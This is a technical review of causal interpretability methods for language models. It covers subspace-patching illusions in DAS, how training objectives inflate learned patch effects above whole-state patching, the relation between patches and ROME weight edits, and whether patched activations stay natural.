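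The results for copying the name were similar. In layer 9, leaving out head 9, the strongest Name Mover, caused the largest drop in IIA. Yet that head alone had an IIA of 0% for the name to be copied, and it took up to 11 heads to come close to the maximum. Wu and colleagues caution that the order in which they added heads affected the results.

These findings weaken the argument from the MLP's low IIA. Head 6 scores 0% by itself, less than the MLP direction, but Wu and colleagues infer that it plays a part because of what happens when they leave it out. A low IIA can therefore mean either that a component contributes nothing or that it contributes too little to change the answer alone. Logit differences can distinguish these cases. The −8% for the whole layer is better evidence that the MLP is irrelevant than the 4% for the direction.

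### The direction in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS. Patching it gives an FLDD of 140.7% and changes 74.8% of answers. Patching the whole residual stream at the same point also works, with an FLDD of 123.6% and 54.8% of answers changed, so the result does not depend on a part that has no effect when patched as a whole. However, even this validated direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream.

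The null-space test used for the MLP doesn't work here because the later layers together read essentially the whole residual stream, leaving no large null space to remove. Makelov and colleagues instead used the query matrices of the three Name Movers, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. Removing everything outside those dimensions lowers the FLDD only to 127.5%. This test is looser than the one for the MLP, because the removed part still has an FLDD of 13.9%. Other heads, including the backup Name Movers, can read that part, and the researchers suggest this is why the trained direction outperforms the Name Mover gradient.

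The two directions are nonetheless similar, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in this space. The trained direction also has 91% of its length in the dimensions the Name Movers read, whereas a random direction would have about half. DAS did not use the attention scores, so this agreement is independent evidence that the direction matches what the heads read.

Among the heads and MLPs that the researchers examined in layers 5 to 8, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the direction for the two name orders; the layer 8 MLP did not. Training on only some of the S-Inhibition heads gave similar directions. The researchers also showed passages of ordinary web text with especially high or low values along the direction, but these selected examples do not measure how well the direction's meaning carries over to such text.

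The checks on which components write to and read from the direction concern ordinary runs, without patching, so they support the claim that the network uses the direction. The output after a patch could only have shown that patching along the direction can change the output, which is all that the evidence supports in the MLP.

Based on this contrast, Makelov and colleagues recommend applying methods such as DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking directions by more than their effect on the output. At a bottleneck, an earlier component cannot send its signal around the patch at the same token. This advice has influenced later work such as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which gives its use of the residual stream as one reason to trust its patching results. But a patch at a bottleneck can still combine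 a direction that varies between inputs with another to which the output is more sensitive, so the additional checks still matter there.

### Larger subspaces, random weights and small datasets

Perhaps the MLP represents name position in many dimensions, so a single direction can't capture it. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces at both locations. They then split each basis vector into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span.

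| Subspace | FLDD | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, 100 dimensions | 62% | 13% |
| MLP, after the split | 17% | 2% |
| Residual stream, 100 dimensions | 190% | 89% |
| Residual stream, after the split | 200% | 86% |

The 200-dimensional subspace contains the original one, so the patch copies everything it copied before and more. In the MLP, the effect still nearly disappears. Once both parts are in the subspace, the patch sets each to its own source value, and differences along the null-space part no longer move the activation along the row-space part. The extra 99 dimensions had therefore not uncovered a representation that works without this transfer. (For the residual stream, the split used the query matrix of a single Name Mover.)

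To test whether the MLP needs to have learned anything, Makelov and colleagues drew random weights and biases for an MLP, scaled so that its output had the usual size. They left the real MLP in place because replacing it might have broken the model. They fed the random MLP the same input, patched a DAS direction in its hidden layer, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference by more than patching the direction in the trained layer did.

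The random layer cannot have learned to represent name position. It only passes on a scrambled copy of the residual stream. In that copy, DAS can find one direction that varies with the order of the names and another that writes towards the Name Movers. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the effect depends more on the MLP's location in the model than on its contents.

If the MLP's position between two communicating components explains these directions, other MLPs in such positions should have similar ones. The researchers checked two conditions for this in GPT-2 small. First, the MLPs' output matrices have full rank, so for every direction in the residual stream, there is a hidden direction that can write to it. Second, information in the residual stream survives the MLP's non-linearity. A linear regression on the hidden activations explained an average of 71% of the variance along random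 residual-stream directions. When the researchers shifted the residual stream one way or the other along a random direction, by 1% of its typical length, a classifier recovered the sign of the shift 87% of the time.

The varying direction has to lie in the null space. The geometry of the activations before the non-linearity predicted their geometry in the null space after it, with an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer except the first. These results make such directions plausible in most MLPs, but the researchers tested only two tasks directly.

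Overfitting could also produce misleading directions. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS at every layer on sentences with only two names and one template, expecting to find working directions everywhere. The small dataset did cause overfitting, as the FLDD was clearly higher on the training sentences than on the full test set. In some layers far from the signal, the FLDD rose above zero but never became large. The strongest directions were still in and around layer 8.

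### Changing a recalled fact

In the factual-recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on just one pair of facts. They formed 40 pairs across eight relations, using facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. For example, a pair could have "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the base and "The Colosseum is in" as the source. They patched an MLP's hidden layer at the last token of the landmark's name, using a DAS direction trained to make "Rome" more likely than "Paris".

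Patching along the trained directions very often changed the answer, but replacing the MLP's whole hidden activation or patching only the row-space part of each direction had a negligible effect. The pattern was the same as in the name task, but stronger.

Wu and colleagues would not endorse this design. With one pair of facts, the high-level model is just "return the source's answer", and many directions could satisfy it without representing anything about landmarks or cities. The researchers also tested each direction on the same pair they had trained it on. DAS learns parameters, so it should be trained on many examples and tested on others. A direction that transferred to new facts would be evidence for a more interesting high-level model.

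The geometry of a single pair supports this criticism. To first order, patching along the direction halfway between the output's gradient and the difference between the two activations almost always changes the output as intended, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

The same geometry explains a result in the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. They found a cosine of about 0.9 between the difference in activations and the null-space part of the trained direction, which they count as confirming the illusion. The gradient lies entirely in the row space, so the null-space part of the halfway direction has to point along the null-space part of the difference. Because the null space makes up three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions, a difference with no special relation to the output matrix would have a cosine of about √0.75, or 0.87, with its own null-space part.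 The measured value is close to what one would expect for any pair of inputs, so it is little evidence about facts in particular.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS as its developers use it, with many training pairs and separate tests. It better supports the narrower claim that patching a subspace can change which fact the model recalls in a layer where replacing the whole activation does not. The name task supports the broader claim about DAS, because its directions passed tests on new names and templates.

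### Patches and rank-one weight edits

Training on one fact at a time is normal in fact editing, where a researcher changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the output matrix W of one MLP to W + **ac**ᵀ. This adds (**c**·**x**)**a** to the layer's output on a hidden activation **x**. ROME sets **a** and **c** so that the layer gives a chosen new output for the subject of the fact, while its outputs on other activations change as little as possible.

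Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where localisation methods do not place the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. A patch along **d**, from source activation **s** into base activation **b**, changes the MLP's output by

(**d**·(**s** − **b**)) W**d**.

If we take this vector as **a** and choose any **c** with **c**·**b** = 1, the edit changes the output at that token by exactly the same amount. Many vectors **c** meet this condition, and ROME's criterion selects the one that least affects typical activations.

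The patch acts on one token in one run, whereas the edit is permanent and acts on every token. When the researchers replaced their 40 patches with the corresponding edits, the logit differences and success rates hardly changed. So if a patch can change a fact through a dormant direction, an edit in the same layer can too, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

The algebra of editing leads to the same conclusion without patches. For any single nonzero activation and any desired output, some rank-one edit makes the layer produce that output. The edit succeeds if later layers respond to the output in the right way, which they can do regardless of where the model originally got the fact.

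Makelov and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a ROME edit and building an intervention on activations to imitate it. An ordinary patch was too weak to match an edit because it uses a direction of length one. They therefore replaced **x** by **x** − (**v**·**x**)**v**, where **v** can have any length, and chose **v** to match the edit as closely as possible. In layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48, the two interventions were very similar in how much they raised the probability of the new answer and how much they disturbed the layer's output.

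When they removed the null-space part of **v**, the effect on the new answer almost disappeared. This is unsurprising given how they constructed **v**. Its row-space part has to produce the output that the edit adds, so only the null-space part could be chosen to respond to the right subject.

The researchers do not call the edits illusory, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it would be a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact. They measured only the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance, and they note that a fuller test would check whether related facts change as they should.

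### The version published at ICLR 2024

When the paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, Atticus Geiger had joined Makelov, Lange and Nanda as an author. Geiger had led the original DAS work and co-written the reply. In the preprint, the other three had thanked Geiger for "thoughtful pushback on framing".

Makelov and colleagues report the same results for the name task in the conference version as in the preprint, but frame them more cautiously. The preprint's abstract describes a general conflict between changing a model's behaviour and finding the features behind it, while the conference abstract attributes the illusions to naive approaches to subspace interventions. In the introduction, they add that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset", which is close to the reply's criticism of the factual-recall experiment. But overfitting cannot fully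 explain the MLP direction in the name task, because that direction worked on unseen names and an unseen template.

The three-unit network has moved to an appendix, which adds a rotated version matching the reply's x − x + x reading. The paper acknowledges in the caption that anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces must treat the two networks as analytically identical. The discussion no longer includes the long defence of the word "illusion", but the word remains in the title. The paper still says the effect is probably common in MLPs between communicating components, but states that it does not prove this.

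The conference version also leaves out the 100-dimensional subspaces and the test on two names, and it derives ROME edits from patches but not the reverse. It refers readers to the preprint as the full version, so these omissions are not retractions. Both versions recommend bottlenecks and checks beyond the output, and both keep the residual-stream direction as an example of DAS finding a variable that the model uses.

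## How the training objective enlarges a learned effect

On the name task in GPT-2 small, patching one trained direction in the residual stream changed more answers than patching the whole residual stream at the same point. The same puzzle appears in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which trained DAS directions for the sentiment of film reviews. A patch scores 0% if it does nothing and 100% if it restores the source run's full logit difference. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 109.8%, while a direction from logistic regression scored 71.1%.

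Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, found larger gaps on a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a sentence beginning "No athlete" can continue with "any", but one beginning "The athlete" needs "some". On this task in Pythia-1b, DAS had a log-odds score of 10.51, compared with 4.41 for whole-state patching. DAS had the largest effects overall of the seven methods compared.

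Whole-state patching already copies everything that the part learned by DAS contains. Effects add up to first order, so if patching the learned part alone has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the rest of the activation moves the output back. The larger effect doesn't show that DAS isolates the variable more cleanly than the other methods do. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore set out to separate the effect that the network itself produces from any excess that comes from how the direction was chosen.

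### Complete and partial cuts

Let z be the logit of the source input's answer minus the logit of the base input's answer. Replacing the entire input changes z by the total effect, T = z(source) − z(base). Whole-state patching at a particular site changes z by some amount G, which is the indirect effect of the input through that site. (Geiger and colleagues define both kinds of effect in terms of interchange interventions.)

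G must equal T at the sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz call complete cuts. One kind is all token positions in a single layer, provided that the base and source inputs have the same length. The other is the final state, which is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Everything after a complete cut depends on the input only through the activations at the cut, so replacing them all with those from the source run exactly reproduces that run's output. This argument needs no linear approximation. A learned direction with an effect above T at a complete cut therefore moves the output further than the source input does.

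Most experiments patch a single position in one layer. This is a partial cut, because the output also depends on the other positions, which still hold their base values. At a partial cut, T is no longer an upper bound, even for whole-state patching. Suppose one position contributes 2x to the output and another contributes −x. If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, replacing the whole input raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the first position raises it to 9, because the second still subtracts 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an example in Pythia-410m, where copying the whole state at a review's adjective and verb produced about 120% of the total effect in two layers. They therefore compare a learned effect at a partial cut with G at the same site.

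The comparison makes sense only if the intended answer is the source input's own answer, as it is in all their tasks. In the two-unit AND network, the patch was meant to transfer p = 1 from the source (1, 0) to the base (0, 1), which should give "true" although the source's own answer is "false". The correct patch raises the score by 1.28, from −1.20 to 0.08. Whole-state patching raises it by only 0.68, because it also copies q = 0. Although the direction is correct, its effect is 1.9 times that of the whole state.

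### What the objectives reward

The usual loss for DAS is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the intended answer after the patch. Arora and colleagues use it, as does *MIB* (2025), another benchmark of interpretability methods. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 60% in the source run. Whole-state patching at a complete cut reproduces this 60%, which gives a loss of 0.51. A direction that raises the probability to 95% has a loss of 0.05, so training selects for it, even though the model gives the answer only 60% on the source input. Tigges and colleagues instead maximised the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

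Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking. An alternative is to aim for a target effect, for example by minimising the squared difference between the patch's effect on each pair and that pair's total effect, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Methods such as logistic regression, or taking the difference between the mean activations of two classes, choose a direction without running any patches, so the size of the effect does not influence the choice.

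CDAS, which Yuntai Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the same patch as DAS but a different loss. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those of the source run. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. In the example above, a patch that reproduced the source run's probabilities exactly, including the 60%, would have the lowest possible loss, and raising the answer's probability to 95% would increase it. Bao and colleagues argue that objectives that maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting.

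### Results just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these objectives on fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect object identification. At the final state, they trained one-dimensional DAS with four objectives: cross-entropy, the squared error aimed at T, the CDAS divergence and the mean effect. They trained with each objective from the same three random directions and measured the results on separate test pairs. After they excluded tasks with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, 1,168 model-task combinations remained.

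With cross-entropy, DAS had an effect significantly above T in 1,103 of them. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With the squared error, the median distance from T was 3%. The medians for CDAS were between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. CDAS can miss T because it matches probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not just the log odds between two answers. Because the data and the starting directions were the same, the differences must come from the loss. Ten passes through the training data instead of one barely changed the cross-entropy results, so unfinished training does not explain them.

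The network still limits how large the excess can be. On tasks with two possible answers, the angle between the readout direction and the mean change in the activation predicted the largest effect of any single direction, with a median error of 2% to 6% per model. Training with cross-entropy typically reached 76% to 97% of this maximum. The maximum also grew with model size, by a median of 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, but the growth was uneven and nearly absent on factual tasks in two of the families.

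The exceptions support this explanation of cross-entropy. In 28 cases, some direction had an effect above T but training with cross-entropy did not find one. All but one of these cases involved sentences whose base answer was always "ever", which the models gave a probability below 1%. The quickest way to increase the log odds on these sentences is to lower the logit of "ever". But the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that logit equals the probability of "ever", so lowering it barely reduces the loss. When the researchers added each pair in the reverse order, training with cross-entropy and searching for the maximum relied on lowering the base answer's logit to nearly the same extent.

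A second variable could be lowering the reference, as q does in the AND network. In the benchmark's subject–verb agreement tasks, the source sentence often changes the noun as well as its number (from "minister" to "senators", for instance). Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that change only the number. On these pairs, the median effect of DAS per model was 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun as the explanation for these tasks.

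The excess also persists on new inputs that resemble the training inputs. On unseen templates for the two-name task, DAS exceeded T in all thirteen cases. When the test sentences used a different grammatical construction, its median effect fell to 0.45 times T, but on those sentences there was often no direction that could exceed T. Tests on held-out pairs can reveal a direction that works only for particular words, but a direction that exceeds T on every pair will pass them.

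### Results inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped every second layer and every region of the sentence on 78 tasks, using six models with up to a billion parameters. This gave 18,221 sites that the difference between the two inputs could reach. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (90%). The median excess at these sites was 0.14 T.

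Because a site may matter only in combination with another, the researchers also used a more generous reference, G*. G* is either the effect of whole-state patching at the site alone or the effect the site adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites.

At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even by this measure. Trained directions nevertheless changed the output at most of them:

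| Training objective | Effect at the final state, relative to T | Sites with a significant learned effect, out of the 4,630 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 (medians per model) | 4,300 |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance of 3% from T | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 0.91 to 1.06 (medians per model) | 3,720 |

Most of these effects were small. For cross-entropy, the median was 0.04 T, and 90% were below 0.43 T. Even so, a researcher who looked only for significant learned effects would flag thousands of places where whole-state patching shows no effect.

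CDAS and the squared error perform much worse here than at the final state because both target the full effect of the source input. A single site inside the network normally produces only part of that effect, so a direction can exceed G by a wide margin without reaching T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the squared error to match each site's own G, the learned effects were close to G. This confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect, although the result is unsurprising because the loss targeted G directly.

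Patching along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction is not trained. Excluding the name tasks, patching along the difference between class means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the mean gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect. Training with cross-entropy is one way to arrive at such a mixture.

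Tanyel and Ayvaz also considered whether two signals might cancel at the sites where patching the whole state has no effect, with DAS picking out one of them. They reply that the later layers receive only the net effect. That is a good reason not to attribute a net contribution to the site, but it does not rule out opposing signals. The same ambiguity arose in the three-unit network, where x − x + x was one possible reading.

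### The part that attention plays

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in how attention heads weight positions. A head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. To first order, a patch changes a position's score in the same way as it changes the output. Patching a direction that combines a component that varies between inputs with one that affects the score can therefore raise the score even when copying the whole state would not.

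Converting the scores to weights can then magnify the result. If a head gives a position a weight of 1%, raising that position's score by 4.6 increases the weight to about 50%, provided the other scores stay the same. The head then copies far more information from that position than it did in either unpatched run.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch while holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching itself. At the 4,300 sites where only the cross-entropy direction had an effect, it removed 75% of that effect. The share removed was 57% to 72% for words such as "any" and for questions with a missing object, but only 16% to 26% for agreement. At the final state, no attention follows the patch, so the excess there must come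 from the geometry of the activation and the readout.

One of their examples uses the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which Qwen2.5-0.5B should complete with "great". The source review is negative and should be completed with "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while DAS had an effect of 0.86 T. With attention frozen, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T. In one training run that the researchers examined closely, the direction raised attention to the verb when the source was negative but lowered it when the source was positive, and in the positive case its effect was only 0.03 T. A direction that only carried sentiment from one review to another should be effective in both cases.

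### The published results again

CausalGym scores a method by taking the largest effect at any region of the sentence in each layer and averaging over layers. In the published tables, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods together did so in 112 of 1,740 entries. To test whether DAS gained its advantage by finding better regions, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps of effects by region and layer in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the regions where DAS did best. The difference in effect there was 1.02 to 1.08 times the gap between the scores, so a better choice of region explains none of the gap.

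They also found that the benchmark's released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 tasks. In five small Pythia models, correcting this raised the difference-of-means score from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and linear probes reached 96–100%. These two very different methods, neither of which uses the patched output, thus agree closely with whole-state patching. DAS still scored about two to four times the whole-state score.

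Arora and colleagues themselves suspected that DAS benefits from access to the output. As a control, they replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and subtracted the effect on this control task from the effect on the real task. In Pythia-1b, the score after subtraction averaged 3.34 for DAS, 4.24 for the better of two probes and 4.29 for whole-state patching. The subtraction removes DAS's lead but does not show which sites on a map are misleading.

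From their DAS map of the "any" task, Arora and colleagues inferred that information about negation moves from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching in the rebuilt map shows the same path, so their account of it holds up. But the DAS map also shows an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8. Whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T there, and freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect, so this part of the DAS map is almost entirely excess.

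The sentiment result is weaker evidence of an effect above 100% than it first appeared. Tigges and colleagues' code patches the direction at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there scores exactly 100%. They reported 109.8% for the direction, but this is the best score over all layers, and the test set has fewer than thirty prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three starting directions and obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The original score is therefore compatible with no excess. The code also trains the direction only at the adjective, so training does not directly optimize for an effect above 100% at the cut where the score is measured.

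### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. Report G* for the site in question, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut, it equals T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G*. If the ratio is significantly above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but G* is not, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

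In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. The comparison needs no further training and at most five patched runs per test pair, not counting the runs that select the second region.

For the verb in the film review, G* is 0.102 T (interval 0.093 to 0.110). The learned effect is 0.86 T, or 8.5 times as large (interval 7.8 to 9.3), and freezing attention removes 89% of it. Patching this direction therefore controls the answer almost as much as replacing the whole review would. But on ordinary inputs, only about a tenth of the total effect passes through the site, so G* is the better guide to how much the model uses it.

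The difference may not show up in accuracy. At the final state, DAS with cross-entropy had an effect above T in 1,103 cases, but its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in only 555 of them. In another 317, both methods were right on every test pair, so accuracy could not have shown the larger effect.

The check can also miss a route that the network uses. G* includes at most one additional region and copies only the last token of each region, so it may be too low if information passes through several places at once. The maps inside the network test only single directions, in models without instruction tuning, so they don't show how much of the excess would remain with larger subspaces at the same sites.

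### The right size along the wrong direction

The check measures only the size of an effect, and many directions can have an effect of the right size, including the mixed direction in the three-unit network.

Changing the loss can even make the direction less certain, because usually only one direction has the largest effect, but many can reach a lower target. Training with cross-entropy from different starting points produced similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.98. With squared error, the median cosine between the trained directions and the one that first-order theory predicts for that loss was only 0.50, although their predicted effects differed by only a few per cent.

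A direction whose measured effect includes an excess can still be related to the variable. Tigges and colleagues trained their directions on simple templates and tested them on real film reviews. The DAS direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 16.8% for logistic regression. Some of that advantage may be excess, but the direction clearly carried over to new text. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the logistic regression direction, so the two methods had found related directions there.

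The clearest case of a direction that passes the check without identifying a causal variable is in the final state. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched along the readout direction, which separates the logits of those answers. The median effect was 1.000 T, and half of the 798 cases fell between 0.997 and 1.003. For "great" and "terrible", this direction would be nearly the same whether the prompts differed in the reviewer's opinion, the presence of a negation, or which of two reviews the question was about. An effect of the right size would therefore not show which of these differences had changed the answer.

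## Whether patched activations are ones the network produces

A patch can have an effect of the right size even if it puts the network into a state that no input would produce. The layers after the patch then receive a vector outside their normal range, so their response may not reflect how they process ordinary text.

### Mixing two runs

Suppose a network's activations at some location always lie on a circle of radius one. The base activation is (0, 1) and the source activation is (1, 0). Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore off the circle. The network never produces this vector, even though each of its coordinates comes from a real run.

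*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching arbitrary coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural activation only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a single subspace, the same reasoning requires every value inside the subspace to occur with every value of the rest of the activation.

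The two-unit AND network meets this condition because p and q occur in all four combinations. That is why the correct patch produced exactly the activation for (1, 1). In text, many features vary together, so some combinations never occur.

Patching the whole state avoids this problem at the patched position, but at a partial cut, the combination of the patched state with the states at other positions may be just as unnatural.

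However, an exact match with a natural state is too strict a standard. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that prompts are countable, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space. They prove that adding a steering vector, computed as a difference of means, almost surely produces a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. The theorem covers added vectors, not subspace patches, but it shows that even a tiny, inconsequential edit can fail the exact test. A useful measure has to show how far the patched state is from natural ones and whether the difference matters.

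### How far patched states move

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those from three common interventions:

| Intervention | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference between two conditions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers | 100 contexts, four token positions each |
| Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations |
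| Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace | Alpaca, one layer | 1,000 activations |

The paper's main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Two sets of natural activations also differ by this measure, so the paper subtracts the distance between them as a baseline. All three interventions produced a distance above this baseline. For the mean difference, the shift was visible in a plot of the two main directions of variation even at layer 10, where the measured distance was smallest.

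The language model results appear in charts without printed values, and the distance depends on the scale of the activations. The experiment therefore shows that divergence is common more clearly than it shows how large the divergence is.

Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report the divergence their interventions introduce. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, does so in units that are easier to interpret. Its intervention moved activations by 1.5% to 3.6% of their length at depth 3 and by 5.3% to 14.3% at depth 25. As a share of the natural spread between prompts, the shift was 6% to 13% at depth 3 and at most 60% at depth 25. The comparison with the spread is more informative because activations may share a large constant part, which makes any shift look small relative to their length.

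### When divergence is harmless

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the patch is meant to support. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway" that does something from finding "the computational pathway" that does it. An unnatural state can be good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second.

The simplest harmless case is a change that the next layer maps to zero. For example, if a layer's weights have rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), adding (1, 1) to its input leaves both outputs unchanged but changes every individual product of weight and input. The addition is therefore harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but not if it is about what each weight contributes.

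Divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a variable b, whose size depends on another variable a: b is ±1 when a is low and ±3 when a is high. Patching b = −1 from a low-a source into a high-a base creates a combination that no input produces. But the patch still correctly shows the effect of a negative b, because −1 and −3 have the same effect on later layers.

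### Hidden pathways and untested contexts

Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. One of their examples is a network with three ReLU units, which output 0 when their input is negative. The network answers "A" if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Inputs of class A activate either the first or the second unit, and inputs of class B activate none.

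Adding the mean difference between the classes to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at 0, but the third rises to 0.5. The network therefore answers "A", as intended, through a unit that no natural input activates.

As a check, the researchers project the patched activation onto the region between the two natural class A activations. The third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer answers "A", which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the patch's success. But the projected point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A activations, and an average of natural activations need not be natural. Its score is 0, so the network does not assign it to class A, and any patch projected there would have failed to produce "A".

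The same patch can also change behaviour in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", and a signal from the context that favours it. The patched network still answers "A" when the signal is 0.5 but answers "C" when it is 0.9, although none of the natural activations would give "C" at 0.9. A test at 0.5 alone would miss this. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend at least checking whether an intervention's effect depends on context.

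### Signals that cancel on ordinary inputs

A second example needs no inactive unit. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and the network's decision depends on its sign. On every natural input, h₁ = h₂, so the first two terms cancel and y is the mean of h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues call the cancelling units balanced subspaces.

| Activation | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
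| Source | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Patch h₂ only | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Patch h₁ only | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Patch h₁ and h₂ | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Patch h₃ and h₄ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |

Patching h₂ reproduces the source's output exactly, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output on natural inputs. If h₁ and h₂ both equal 2 minus the mean of h₃ and h₄ on every input, as they do here, patching h₂ gives the source's output for every base and source, not just this pair, so its IIA would be 100%.

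Grant and colleagues, like Makelov and colleagues, think such subspaces are unlikely in practical models. If the activations are a weight matrix times an input, exact cancellation for every possible input requires two rows of the matrix to be multiples of each other. They allow an exception when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

This estimate applies to pairs of individual units, so it is less reassuring about a method that searches all directions. In the example, the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) is dormant because h₁ − h₂ is always 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) is causally disconnected because its readout weight is 0. The unit h₂ is an equal mixture of these two directions. Balanced subspaces are therefore the same mixture as in the three-unit network, described in different axes, and DAS can form it even when no two units happen to cancel. The exception for inputs that vary in few directions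 also matters, since many patching experiments use only a few sentence templates.

### Training patches to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss, which they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each patch, they work out which values the high-level model's variables should have afterwards. They find natural inputs with exactly those values and average their activations to get a target **t**. For a patched activation **p**, the added loss is

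½|**p** − **t**|² − ½cos(**p**, **t**),

which is smallest when the two vectors coincide. A weight ε sets its strength relative to the usual loss on the output.

They first applied it to Boundless DAS in Alpaca. For small values of ε, the earth mover's distance fell while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. They do not claim this holds for larger ε. The dataset contained few inputs with the required values, so they had to generate a matching input for every patch. When no input can have those values, no matching input exists to serve as the target.

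A modified version applies the loss only within the subspaces for the model's variables. The researchers tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, sixteen dimensions of noise and ten classes. Here the CL loss replaced the usual loss altogether:

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| CL only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters without lowering IIA. In another test, they trained on one group of classes and tested on a group with different spacing, and the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, those with a larger distance in training tended to have lower IIA on the unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73). But these runs covered only three training objectives and two groups of classes, so another difference between the objectives might explain part of the correlation. By the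 fitted slope, the 0.025 reduction in distance shown in the table corresponds to an IIA gain of less than one percentage point.

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The loss reduces both harmful and harmless divergence. Its target is also an average, and their ReLU example shows that an average can be unnatural.

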